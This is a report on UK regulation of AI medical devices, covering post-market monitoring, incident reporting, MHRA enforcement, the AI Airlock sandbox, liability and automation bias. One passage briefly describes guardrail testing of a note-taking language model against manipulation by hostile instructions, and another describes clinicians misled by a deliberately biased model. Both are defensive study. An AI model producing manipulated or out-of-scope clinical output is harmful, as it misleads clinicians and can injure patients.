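| Ten hospitals, all affected | 5.5 points | 340 | About 3 months |
| Ten hospitals, only one affected | 0.55 points | 32,000 | About 23 years |

Pooling hospitals' data works very well for detecting a bad software update that affects every hospital at once, but it is nearly useless for detecting a problem at one hospital that has changed its machines if everyone looks only at the average. A national system would need to record the machine, its software and the AI version for each screening, so that analysts could compare similar machines across the country. The Commission's proposal to share more information would therefore help most if the shared data included these details.

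More frequent testing also increases the risk of false alarms. If the group ran a separate 5% test every quarter, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years even if nothing changed. Some statistical methods allow for repeated looks at the data, but they require stronger evidence or more cancers.

The right response to the alarm isn't obvious. At 75%, the hospital's system would still find slightly more cancers than the Swedish radiologists did without AI, so switching it off might leave women worse off, at least until the hospital had found the cause. But a company that promised 80.5% should not be able to let performance fall to the old standard without telling anyone.

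### Quicker warning signs

A hospital can detect some changes long before the cancers are counted, because it doesn't need a diagnosis to track how often the AI flags a scan, how many images it rejects and whether the images look different from last month's.

De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial AI product on past mammograms from almost 56,000 women in a UK regional screening programme. With the threshold set in advance, the AI would have recalled 48% of women for further tests, while the real service recalled 5%. Adjusting the threshold reduced the AI's figure to 13%. They also found that its recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines.

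The hospital in the example screens about 385 women a week. If its AI normally flagged 5% of them, a threefold rise would increase weekly flags from 19 to 58, and staff would notice within days. But the fall in sensitivity from 80.5% to 75% would remove only eight correct flags a year from a total of about 1,000 flags, too few to notice in a weekly chart.

A change in alerts can also mean that the patients have changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) examined software that warned staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early in the pandemic, total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of the remaining patients were very ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. The rise was a reason to investigate, but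 staff could not tell from it alone whether the software had got worse.

The images can change without much effect on accuracy, so accuracy can be a poor guide to such changes. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether different methods could detect the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They concluded that monitoring performance alone was not a good way to detect such a shift, and that detection depended heavily on sample size and on the patients. A careful company would track both the images and accuracy, and accept that some of the changes it detects will be harmless.

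The fixed test set that a company uses to check its updates is less useful here. Its images came from the old machines, so testing on them would not reveal a problem caused by new ones.

It is still unclear how often deployed medical AI gets worse. The mammography researchers used past images, the pandemic was an extreme event, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking failure than a year without problems. Newton's Tree, the monitoring company, says it has found that performance can change once systems are in routine use, but this doesn't show how many systems change or by how much. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry, writes that a decline can go unnoticed for months when a model meets unfamiliar data or patients. The screening example suggests that a modest decline could go unnoticed for years if the hospital works alone.

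### Harm that nobody reports

When routine monitoring fails, regulators depend on people to report problems. Evidence from the United States suggests that such reports are scarce for AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports made to the FDA about 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. It found 943 reports, more than 98% of which concerned fewer than five devices. Problems with other devices probably went unreported.

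The reports that do arrive often lack the detail needed to establish whether the AI was involved. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 described problems that might have involved the AI, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell.

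Neither study measures under-reporting directly, because nobody knows how many incidents really happened. Even so, a hospital manager who sees no reports about a product shouldn't conclude that it is safe.

Britain's main route for reporting harm from medical devices is the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, for doctors to report suspected side effects of medicines. It now covers devices too. Even after decades of reporting, most side effects of medicines still go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

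AI makes harm harder to recognise and report. A patient who gets a rash after taking a new pill has some reason to suspect the pill, but a patient whose stroke was missed may not know that software read the scan. Even the doctor may not know which product the hospital uses, let alone which version was running at the time. Reporting is also uncomfortable for a doctor who followed the software, because it means reporting their own mistake.

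According to *What future UK regulation of AI in healthcare looks like now*, a summary of the Call for Evidence by the law firm Burges Salmon, healthcare professionals and providers wanted more consistent reporting of incidents, while industry wanted guidance on how reporting should work, particularly in surveillance after sale. A shared definition of an AI incident would help both. At present, one hospital might report every missed fracture while another reports only those that led to an operation.

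A better form would ask for the product, its version, the hospital, what the software produced and what doctors later found. Busy staff won't look all of this up, so the software should fill in most of it. A doctor could press a button next to a wrong result, add a sentence and send the report to both the MHRA and the company. The designers would have to keep patients' details out of reports where possible and make sure the company couldn't filter them before the regulator saw them.

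This would still miss errors that no doctor notices, which the random sample is meant to find. Voluntary reports are better at revealing unusual failures that no one thought to measure, such as an alert sent to the wrong ward. The NHS needs both, and more Yellow Cards would not replace a proper count of errors.

### What the public could see

The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular AI-enabled device, including adverse incidents. The MHRA compares this with its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which let anyone see the suspected side effects reported for a medicine.

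These profiles come with a warning that a report doesn't prove the medicine caused the problem. AI products would need a similar warning, along with figures for how often hospitals use them. Suppose one product has 50 reports after two million scans, and another has five after 2,000. The first has ten times as many reports, but that is one per 40,000 scans, compared with one per 400 for the second. Without the number of scans, a patient or a hospital would probably choose the second product, despite its higher rate of reports.

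Public counts of reports can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that makes reporting easy will collect more reports than a rival that hides the form, so it may look more dangerous. Performance figures that every company calculates in the same way would be fairer, because they depend less on who chose to report. Companies may argue that such figures reveal commercial secrets, but that is a weak reason not to publish how many cancers a model misses, even if it is a reasonable one for withholding the model's details.

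A public database would perhaps help hospitals more than patients. Few patients will look up software during an emergency such as a suspected stroke, but a hospital manager could use the database to compare products before choosing one, and a doctor who suspects a fault could check whether other hospitals have seen it.

### The power to fine companies

The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 already provides for the financial penalties that news reports presented as new. Under its scheme, the authorities can fine a company without taking it to court if they are satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that it has committed an offence under device law. The company can appeal to a tribunal. Ministers had to publish guidance before the scheme could operate, and the MHRA does not appear to have fined a device maker under it.

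The Act also provides for several kinds of notice. A compliance notice orders a company to correct a breach. A suspension notice temporarily stops it from supplying a device, and a safety notice can restrict or prohibit supply for longer. An information notice requires it to give the regulator the information it needs. Ignoring a notice is a criminal offence, punishable by a fine (unlimited in England and Wales) or a short prison sentence.

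How much the Commission's recommendation would add depends on how ministers carry it out. They could use the existing scheme, which would need less new law than the headlines suggest. They could also lower the standard of proof, cover more kinds of breach or link the maximum fine to a company's turnover, any of which would probably need legislation. A link to turnover is attractive because a fine that would bankrupt a small company might be trivial to a multinational.

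If the MHRA fined every company whose product became less accurate, it could discourage companies from monitoring their products. It should instead fine only companies that fail to monitor, conceal what they find or ignore a warning. If a product has simply got worse, the regulator can order a correction or stop supply. A company that promptly reports a decline should be able to expect help fixing it.

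The opposite risk is that companies treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Checking thousands of scans is expensive, and a rival that skips the work can charge hospitals less. Enforcement therefore protects careful companies as well as patients, as long as companies that break the rules have a real chance of being caught. For that, MHRA staff have to read the performance reports, question odd figures and sometimes inspect the underlying data.

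### Who pays for the checking

Harvey argues that the shift towards monitoring will help patients and developers only if authorities properly enforce and fund it. This is the hardest objection to answer because monitoring, unlike an assessment before sale, lasts as long as the product does and grows with every hospital that buys it.

As a rough estimate, if a radiologist takes five minutes to re-read a head scan, a yearly sample of 1,000 scans would take about 83 hours, or a little over two working weeks. That is manageable for one product. A hospital with 20 AI products that each needed the same effort would need about 1,700 hours a year, which is roughly one full-time specialist, and the NHS bought many of these products because it doesn't have enough specialists.

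Hospitals could reduce this by sharing one national sample for each product, provided it included enough different scanners and patients. They could also check new and high-risk products closely and stable ones less often. Software can do some of the routine counting.

The company should probably pay for most of the work, because it profits from the product and can spread the cost across its customers. But those customers are mainly NHS hospitals, so the NHS would pay part of the cost through higher prices. A levy that companies pay into a common fund, with the MHRA or another public body choosing the reviewers, would stop companies from choosing their own. The levy would need to be lower for small companies, or it would drive some of them out of the market.

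Hospitals also have duties here, and their readiness varies widely. The Royal College of Radiologists told the MHRA that good monitoring would give doctors the confidence to use AI. That may be true, but its members would also do much of the extra reading and would need time for it in their contracts.

### What has changed since October

The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, including those on monitoring and enforcement, and the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out initial next steps for all of them. The most immediate step for surveillance is the third phase of AI Airlock, which will test monitoring methods on real products. The MHRA expects the results to inform its future guidance. Until new rules or guidance arrive, the 2025 surveillance regulations and the 2021 Act continue to apply.

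In March 2025 the government accepted an earlier recommendation that manufacturers and others should work together on standards for monitoring safety and performance after sale, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). Such a standard could specify how many cancers the screening company should count, how it should compare its machines and how large a fall in performance it must report, all of which the company now largely decides for itself.

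## Testing the rules on real products: the AI Airlock sandbox

The MHRA plans to work out some of these monitoring rules in AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox. There, companies and the MHRA use a product to find out whether the rules make sense for it and which rules are unclear, whereas in an ordinary assessment an approved body checks whether the product meets the rules.

The Airlock doesn't approve products or issue certificates, and a medical device that has been through it still needs the same registration or outside assessment as any other. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a supplier's place in the Airlock as evidence that its product is safe.

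### Three ways to test a product

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* describes three settings for tests. In a simulation, experts work through scenarios around a table. In a virtual test, testers feed the software information in a digital test space and check how it responds. In a real-world test, the software runs where doctors would eventually use it, but nobody uses its output to make decisions about patients.

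A real-world test resembles the silent run that a careful hospital might do with the Leeds stroke tool. It can show whether software copes with untidy records and busy clinics, at little risk to patients. But the MHRA's Phase 2 report defines real-world testing as the use of retrospective or synthetic data, which is looser than the term suggests. Anyone who reads that a product did well in the real world should therefore ask whose data the company used.

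### From four products to seven

The MHRA launched the Airlock in spring 2024 with a roughly year-long pilot of four products. One was Philips software that used generative AI to write the "impression", or short conclusion, of a radiology report. Validating such a tool requires data from a wide range of patients, which is hard to obtain. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* mentions synthetic data in this context. The pilot also explored how to explain an AI product's results to regulators, clinicians and patients, who each need a different kind of explanation.

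The MHRA opened a second phase in June 2025 with £1 million of funding (*AI breakthroughs drive expansion of ‘Airlock’ testing programme*, 2025). Companies had three weeks to apply and had to show that their product could benefit patients, was innovative, raised a regulatory problem and was ready for testing. The MHRA received 51 applications, 76% of them from micro and small enterprises. About two-thirds of the products were prototypes or at a pre-clinical stage, and 14% were already on the market.

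The MHRA had planned to take up to four products but chose seven, which it lists in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). It picked them to cover three problems left over from the pilot: how to keep generative AI within its intended purpose, how to measure the performance of AI diagnostics, and how to manage updates and monitoring. Three products went through virtual and real-world tests, while the other four took part only in workshops.

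| Product | What it does | Main question | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes up consultations | When does note-taking start to influence diagnosis? | All three settings |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Coach and monitor people who are losing weight | When does wellness support become medical? | Workshop |
| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Analyses images of bowel tissue for cancer | Which measures of performance are suitable? | All three settings |
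| Octopath | Analyses tissue images for cancer | Can one method of evaluation suit many algorithms? | Workshop |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital | Can an NHS data platform support monitoring and updates? | All three settings |
| Dermosight (DeepX) | Helps assess suspected skin cancers | How can a company detect and correct bias between skin tones? | Workshop |
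| Eye2Gene | Helps identify inherited eye disease | How can a company monitor a tool for rare diseases? | Workshop |

### A note-taking tool that strayed from its purpose

The maker of TORTUS tested two guardrails, safeguards that limit what a language model produces. The Shell finds and removes invented content, and the Context Guardrail is meant to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. The company tested both in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run, in which the software processed material from real use without affecting care.

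The Shell worked well in both settings. The Context Guardrail significantly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual test but had no significant effect in the real-world test, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software. The guardrail may still be worth having, since one successful attack could do a lot of harm. But a hospital that saw only the virtual result would have expected a benefit in everyday notes that the real-world test did not find.

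About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of output outside the tool's intended purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them. The Shell presumably accounts for most of the improvement. Such output isn't always dangerous; a note might name a diagnosis that the doctor didn't mention but would agree with. The MHRA's report doesn't include the number of notes or a breakdown of how serious the problems were, so the percentages are best read as a warning about this type of product.

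The TORTUS findings raise a problem for the MHRA's own July guidance, which leaves many summarising tools outside device law because they add no clinical judgement of their own. Under the guidance, unintended outputs don't in themselves create a new intended purpose. If other tools behave like TORTUS, a product could produce notes with unintended clinical judgements one time in five and still not be regulated as a medical device.

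TORTUS also achieved a precision of 0.989 in real-world testing. Precision normally means the share of a tool's output that is correct. If 11 in every 1,000 statements were wrong and each note contained 30 statements, about 28% of notes would have at least one error, assuming the errors were spread at random. Precision also doesn't measure what the tool leaves out.

The Airlock's expert committee, which includes approved bodies, other regulators and NHS representatives, discussed how well AI products need to perform. Some members thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee that error rate themselves. The discussions also produced a proposal to judge errors by severity as well as frequency, which makes sense because a misspelt street name and a wrong dose would otherwise count the same.

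### When software sees more than the pathologist

The difficulty with the two cancer products was deciding what to compare them with. Octopath's software detected 32% more mitoses (dividing cells) than pathologists did. If pathologists marked 100 cells on a set of slides and the software marked the same 100 plus 32 others, a comparison with the pathologists would count 32 of its 132 marks (24%) as false alarms. But molecular staining indicated that a high proportion of the software's detections were biologically plausible, so the usual comparison could count correct detections as errors.

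The company offered these figures as an illustration, and they aren't evidence that patients would benefit. Doctors grade some cancers partly by counting dividing cells, using thresholds based on human counts. A more sensitive count could put patients in a higher grade, and perhaps on heavier treatment, even though their disease is no worse. Octopath's sensitivity was about 91% but varied notably from week to week, which the company attributed to changes in the patients.

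Panakeia proposed the test replacement rate as another measure for its bowel cancer product. This is the share of cases in which the software gives a definite answer, so that the laboratory could skip a further test. A regulator needs to see this rate alongside the accuracy figure, because a company can make its software look more accurate by having it give no definite answer in difficult cases.

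Panakeia also compared two versions of the software. For the second, it applied stricter quality checks to its data and optimised the model. Performance improved, while the intended purpose, clinical claim and risk class stayed the same. The company concluded that such an update need not count as a significant change, but that current guidance doesn't make this clear. Panakeia would benefit from that interpretation, but the case is a fair example of an update that regulators should be able to handle quickly. A predetermined change control plan wouldn't help, because the draft British provisions don't cover general diagnostics of this kind.

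Independent test data would make such comparisons easier to trust. Drawing on a literature review, Panakeia suggested that a national reference dataset should include borderline cases, patients from different backgrounds and slides from laboratories with different practices. Nobody has decided who would own and update it. Companies would also have to be prevented from training their AI on it.

### Linking updates to monitoring

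NHS England worked out a change plan for its Safe Summarisation tool that is more detailed than the general principles. The plan covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring system. Each type of change has its own trigger, required evidence, human sign-off and red, amber or green status.

Most usefully, the team uses the same measures to monitor the tool and to approve its updates. These include how often summaries contain invented facts, how complete they are and how well the patient's record supports them. If a new prompt makes summaries shorter but pushes completeness below the agreed level, the team can't release it. This approach would also suit the Leeds company, which could otherwise use one set of measures to monitor its product in hospitals and another to test updates. The team still needed clinicians to check that the automatic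 scores matched what matters for patients.

DeepX asked whether a plan could let clinicians gradually stop confirming its software's results. The software would stay the same, but a missed skin cancer would have one less chance of being caught. The MHRA concluded that the type of technical change can't on its own determine whether a change is significant. A regulator also has to look at who uses the product, how much they check its results and what happens if it is wrong.

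Numan's health coach showed how this can happen gradually. Remembering a customer's symptoms, explaining blood results and tailoring advice to a condition may each look harmless, but together they led workshop participants to see the product as a medical device. The MHRA therefore suggests that companies periodically review how their features work in combination.

### How much seven products can teach

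Testing a small group of products is a good way to expose gaps in the rules. One Panakeia update shows that a company can't easily tell from existing guidance whether an update needs a new assessment. The MHRA would learn little more from 50 companies with the same problem.

Seven products are too few to show how common a problem is. TORTUS's 39% is almost no guide to the rate for a rival with a different model and guardrails. The agency also chose the seven from companies that had volunteered, based on the breadth of what it could learn from them. A firm that skimps on monitoring is unlikely to volunteer, so the Airlock will mostly reveal the difficulties of companies that are trying to comply.

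The companies also tested their own products. The MHRA describes each case study as the candidate's "own exploration" of the problem. MHRA staff helped design the tests and interpret the results, then used the results to write recommendations. This is a reasonable way to find questions for a regulator, but it provides weaker evidence than a test by people with no stake in the product. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated Phase 2 independently, but its job was to assess how well the programme worked, not to check the companies' results.

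One of the main conclusions is that doctors check AI output less as they come to trust it. This is plausible, and experiments such as the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues support it, but here it rests largely on what workshop participants expected. A shadow run can't test it because no doctor depends on the output. Measuring it would take months of ordinary use, with records of how long doctors spend reviewing each note and how much of it they change.

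Virtual and real-world testing took about five months, but technical experts told Woodnewton that six to 12 months would be more appropriate. Some participants found the workshops too theoretical or thought people with regulatory expertise dominated them.

### What participants gain

The MHRA charges participants no fee, and its application page for Phase 2 said that taking part could reduce a product's risks before launch and "may benefit" its route to market. Companies outside the Airlock can email the MHRA questions, but they don't get the weekly meetings that pilot participants had. One participant, quoted by the MHRA when it announced a later stage of the programme, said these meetings had sped up its development work.

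The association of approved bodies is a partner in the programme, so participants can also gain an advantage by learning how the organisations that may later assess their products think. Officials who have worked closely with a company for months may find it harder to be strict with it later. Nothing in the published reports suggests that this has happened, but the risk grows as the programme becomes permanent.

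The MHRA names NHS England among the organisations represented on the Airlock's governance board, which ratified the choice of Phase 2 products, including NHS England's own. The Phase 2 report doesn't record whether NHS England's representative stepped aside. A short public note on such conflicts would take the MHRA little effort.

For anything beyond a workshop, participating companies had to pay for their own studies and find their own data and test sites. A start-up without a hospital partner might therefore have had no way to test a good regulatory question. Participants also complained about the administrative burden.

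The fairest remedy for participants' head start is to publish what they learn quickly and in enough detail for competitors to use, because any delay prolongs the advantage. The MHRA published its programme report and workshop summaries in June 2026, some months after the workshops, and said that the seven case studies would follow separately.

### Which rules came from the Airlock

The most consistent complaint Woodnewton heard was that the Airlock needed to produce clearer guidance. One participant said its real value would come when its lessons were "translated into guidance and regulation". The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page states that the reports are not formal guidance, so a company can't rely on them in a dispute with an approved body.

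Finished MHRA guidance is hard to trace to the Airlock with confidence. The July guidance on note-taking tools is the best candidate. It appeared weeks after the Phase 2 report, and both say that a disclaimer cannot keep a product within its purpose. But the Commission had also been working on these tools as an urgent task, and the MHRA's older guidance already took more than a product's small print into account.

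The link to the draft regulations of May 2026 is weaker, because they already provided for change plans when the MHRA published its Phase 2 report the following month. Officials may, however, have drawn on earlier results. The clearest link is to the draft guidance on managing changes that the MHRA has promised for December. The Phase 2 report recommends that such guidance explain how monitoring results should trigger an update, what an update must achieve and how to return to the previous version.

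The Airlock's influence on the Commission is also hard to measure. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) states that the programme contributed directly to the Commission's evidence. The pilot may well have done so early on. But by late January 2026 the commissioners had settled on their central idea, which was to move some of the burden of proof to the period after sale. At that point, Phase 2 testing had only just begun and its workshops had not yet taken place.

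Members of the Airlock's expert committee noted that nobody verifies the intended purpose of a Class I device when it enters the market. They proposed publishing the statement of intended purpose alongside the registration, which would be easy to do and would let a hospital or a competitor notice when a product's advertising goes further than its stated purpose. Baroness Merron said in 2025 that the government had no plans to require publication.

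### Phase 3

Phase 3 focuses on monitoring devices after they are sold and regulating them throughout their life. The Department of Health and Social Care is providing £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, or £3.6 million in all, which the MHRA says frees the programme from the limits of yearly funding. The annual amount is only slightly more than the £1 million announced for Phase 2, so the main benefit is the longer funding period.

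Longer tests matter a great deal for monitoring, but three years is still short for some products. In the breast screening example, one hospital would need nearly two and a half years just to screen enough women to detect a modest fall in accuracy. The MHRA could learn faster by simulating such a fall. A company could feed its monitoring system stored images from a different scanner, or results with a known number of errors, and measure how long the system takes to flag the problem.

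When applications opened on 6 October 2026, the MHRA invited developers of eligible AI-enabled medical devices to apply. Its programme page now describes a wider group, including academics and developers of related products. A company that sells software for monitoring other firms' AI, such as Newton's Tree, could presumably apply. Its experience would be useful, but it would be helping to test rules that could create demand for its own product.

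The MHRA said it would select the first group in November 2026. In early December its programme page still invited applications and listed no participants. The selection may still have happened on schedule, because the agency plans to list companies only once they have joined. In Phase 2, the governance board approved the participants in September, but the MHRA didn't announce them until mid-October.

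The MHRA and NICE have opened a separate sandbox for mental health products. The sandbox, announced on 23 November in the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), is part of a programme funded by the health research charity Wellcome. The MHRA cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used AI chatbots for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots may not be medical devices.

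Working with NICE from the start could spare companies from producing duplicate evidence. NICE will use the project to develop its methods, without affecting its live evaluations.

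## Dividing responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians

When a company tests software in a hospital through AI Airlock, clinicians do not use its output to treat patients, so a mistake harms no one. In ordinary care a mistake can injure a patient, and it may be hard to establish who was at fault. In Our Health Partnership's *Between Innovation and Integrity* (2025), a practising clinician on the National AI Commission asked who is responsible when a system learns or adapts: "the developer, the deployer, or the doctor?" The minutes of the Commission's second meeting show that commissioners saw unclear liability as a significant obstacle to adoption. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents to the Call for Evidence, depending on the group, thought the legal framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it.

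The Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. The model mainly sets out what each must do to prevent harm, with much less detail on who pays if harm still occurs.

### What each party would do

The table draws on HTN's account of the recommendations and on the MHRA's summary of what they could mean for professionals.

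| Party | Main duty today | What the Commission would add |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Show that the device is safe for its intended purpose and monitor it after sale | Risk controls written into contracts, and more attention to how people use the tool |
| Healthcare provider | Provide safe care, including when it uses software | A check of its own AI readiness, governance for each product, and sharing what it learns |
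| Professional | Use reasonable skill and care | Better information about tools, more training and easier ways to give feedback |
| Regulators and health departments | Regulate devices, providers and professions separately | Guidance for manufacturers, a readiness toolkit and work on redress |

Hospitals would take on the most new work, though NHS clinical safety standards in England already require both the manufacturer and the hospital to name a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. But the manufacturer and the hospital can easily make different assumptions in their logs about who is monitoring each hazard.

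The Commission wants contracts to set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both sides. For a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the manufacturer might promise to warn the hospital before each update. The hospital might promise to train every new nurse and to tell the manufacturer before changing any system that supplies data to the tool. They would also need to agree on who can switch it off overnight.

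The terms of such a contract depend on bargaining power. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee was discussing AI in general, and an NHS trust buying from a ten-person start-up may well be the stronger party. A standard NHS contract would help whichever side is weaker.

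### Getting a hospital ready

The NHS's existing framework for AI readiness, *Shaping safer AI adoption*, distinguishes an organisation's ability to make an informed choice about a product from its ability to put that product into practice safely. A hospital with an excellent purchasing committee may still have nobody to investigate faults at weekends. The framework helps managers consider harms to finances, daily operations, staff and the service patients receive, and match them with controls.

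The Commission recommends that DHSC and the devolved health departments develop a toolkit tailored to specific medical products. Tailoring makes sense because a hospital that is ready for a note-taking tool may not be ready for one that decides who sees a doctor first. Providers would use the toolkit to assess themselves, choose risk controls and set up governance. But self-assessment has the same weakness as Class I self-declaration, especially if a good result gives a hospital earlier access to new products through staged authorisation.

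Providers would also share their methods and, in return, get access to a repository of emerging practice. Reports of failures would probably be the most useful entries, but a hospital defending a claim for damages has good reason not to disclose them. Letting hospitals report failures anonymously would help.

Governance within a hospital could be fairly simple. One clinician could be responsible for each tool, and someone in the IT department could keep a list of the systems that supply its data. A committee could review errors every month and have the authority to suspend the tool. Staff would then be more likely to notice small changes elsewhere in the hospital.

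### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI triage tool that reads patients' observations and blood results to estimate their risk of sepsis. The hospital then replaces its electronic records system, and the new system stores lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in severe sepsis, under a different code. The tool can no longer find the result, and its makers designed it to treat a missing lactate as normal. Nobody retests the tool after the change.

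In April a 61-year-old woman arrives feverish and confused. Her lactate is high, but the tool rates her as low risk. The triage nurse accepts the rating and leaves her in the waiting room. A doctor sees her five hours later, by which time she is in septic shock. She survives but loses a leg.

English courts have decided very little about harm caused by AI. The best guide is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. Overall, the taskforce believes existing principles can deal with AI without a special legal framework, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).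 The statement doesn't bind judges, but they are likely to consider it.

### Who might be liable

The woman would probably sue the hospital trust first. Software isn't a legal person, so the trust can't be liable for its conduct in the way it is for a nurse's. But a hospital also has a duty to treat its patients safely that it can't delegate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce therefore thinks a hospital is likely to be liable if AI causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing its use. The barristers' chambers Deka explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) that diagnosis is an integral part of the care a trust has taken on.

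It is less clear how a court would judge the software's own performance, since a doctor can also miss sepsis without being negligent. The woman may not need to argue that the software performed badly, because she can say the trust was careless when it changed the records system without checking a safety tool that depended on it.

Her lawyers would also look at what the nurse did. English law normally asks whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would have accepted the nurse's conduct, and whether their view withstands logical scrutiny. A professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't properly oversee its outputs, risks being found negligent, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The firm advises healthcare providers to train users before deployment. Professionals could also be negligent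 for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have.

The nurse is unlikely to pay damages personally, because the trust is liable for its employees' negligence and NHS Resolution, an NHS body, handles the claim. The nurse could still face disciplinary action and an investigation by the nursing regulator.

The AI triage company might also owe the woman a duty. Deka gives the taskforce's example of software that interprets scans. The developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The triage company knew how its product handled missing results, and hospitals change their records systems often enough for it to have expected the problem. The company would probably reply that it told hospitals in its manual to retest the tool after any such change.

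The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995) on how liability may be split between a doctor and a supplier. A woman's breast implant had ruptured, and the Supreme Court of Canada held the manufacturer liable because it had not adequately warned her surgeon of the risk. By analogy, a clear warning to hospitals about missing data would help the triage company much more than a vague line on page 80.

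The woman could also bring a claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must show that a defect in the product caused her injury, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Act was written for goods, so it is uncertain whether it covers software that a hospital downloads or uses online. The company could also argue that the tool had no defect when it was supplied and went wrong only after the hospital changed its records. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, is reviewing these rules. Its consultation, described in *Product liability*, closes on 14 January 2027.

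### Proving that the delay caused the injury

Even if everyone agrees that the tool failed, the woman must show that the failure caused the loss of her leg. If experts say that immediate antibiotics would have saved the leg in 55 of 100 similar patients, she has shown that prompt treatment would probably have saved hers, and she can recover full compensation. If the figure is 45, she would normally receive nothing for the leg. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late cancer diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance.

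When several causes combine to produce a single injury, a claimant may succeed under the principle of material contribution by showing that a breach of duty made a real contribution to it. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this can't apply to AI. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), which didn't involve AI, a hospital's delay in treating appendicitis had allowed sepsis to develop and damage a man's heart and lungs. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held that the delay had materially contributed to the damage.

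If the trust pays the woman, it can seek a share of the compensation from the AI company, and perhaps from the records supplier if that firm had promised existing tools would keep working. A contract can decide how the organisations share the cost, but can't remove the woman's claim against a company whose negligence injured her.

### What the proposals would change in this case

The proposals would do more to prevent the injury than to help the woman afterwards.

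| Stage | What went wrong | How the proposals might help |
|---|---|---|
| Before the records change | The hospital didn't tell the AI company | The contract could require notice and a joint test |
| In the weeks afterwards | Nobody noticed that lactate results were missing | Hospital governance and the manufacturer's monitoring could reveal the gap |
| At triage | The screen showed "low risk" without a warning | Better design could make missing data obvious |
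| After the injury | The woman had to find out what happened and prove the cause | DHSC would bring organisations together to secure access to redress |

In court, the AI company would also have a much better case for paying less if the hospital had agreed in the contract to retest the tool and then didn't. Similarly, a trust that had listed retesting among its controls in a readiness assessment, and declared itself ready, would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have expected the failure. Some hospitals may therefore write cautious, vague assessments on legal advice, which would defeat the purpose of the assessments.

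The model would not lower the standard of proof or reverse the burden of proof. The woman would still need experts, medical records and the tool's technical logs, and would still have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

If an AI tool makes a mistake, the hospital and the manufacturer may both say that a nurse was there to check it. Experiments suggest that this check is a weak safeguard. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%.

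Some participants also saw an image that explained the AI's output by highlighting the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the improvement over seeing no explanation was too small to rule out chance. A company that offers explanations to make up for opaque software should have to show that they help real users find errors.

Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already had AI training. Each worked on six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Doctors given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those given suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The second group's average includes the three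 cases without planted errors, so its scores on the other three were presumably lower still.

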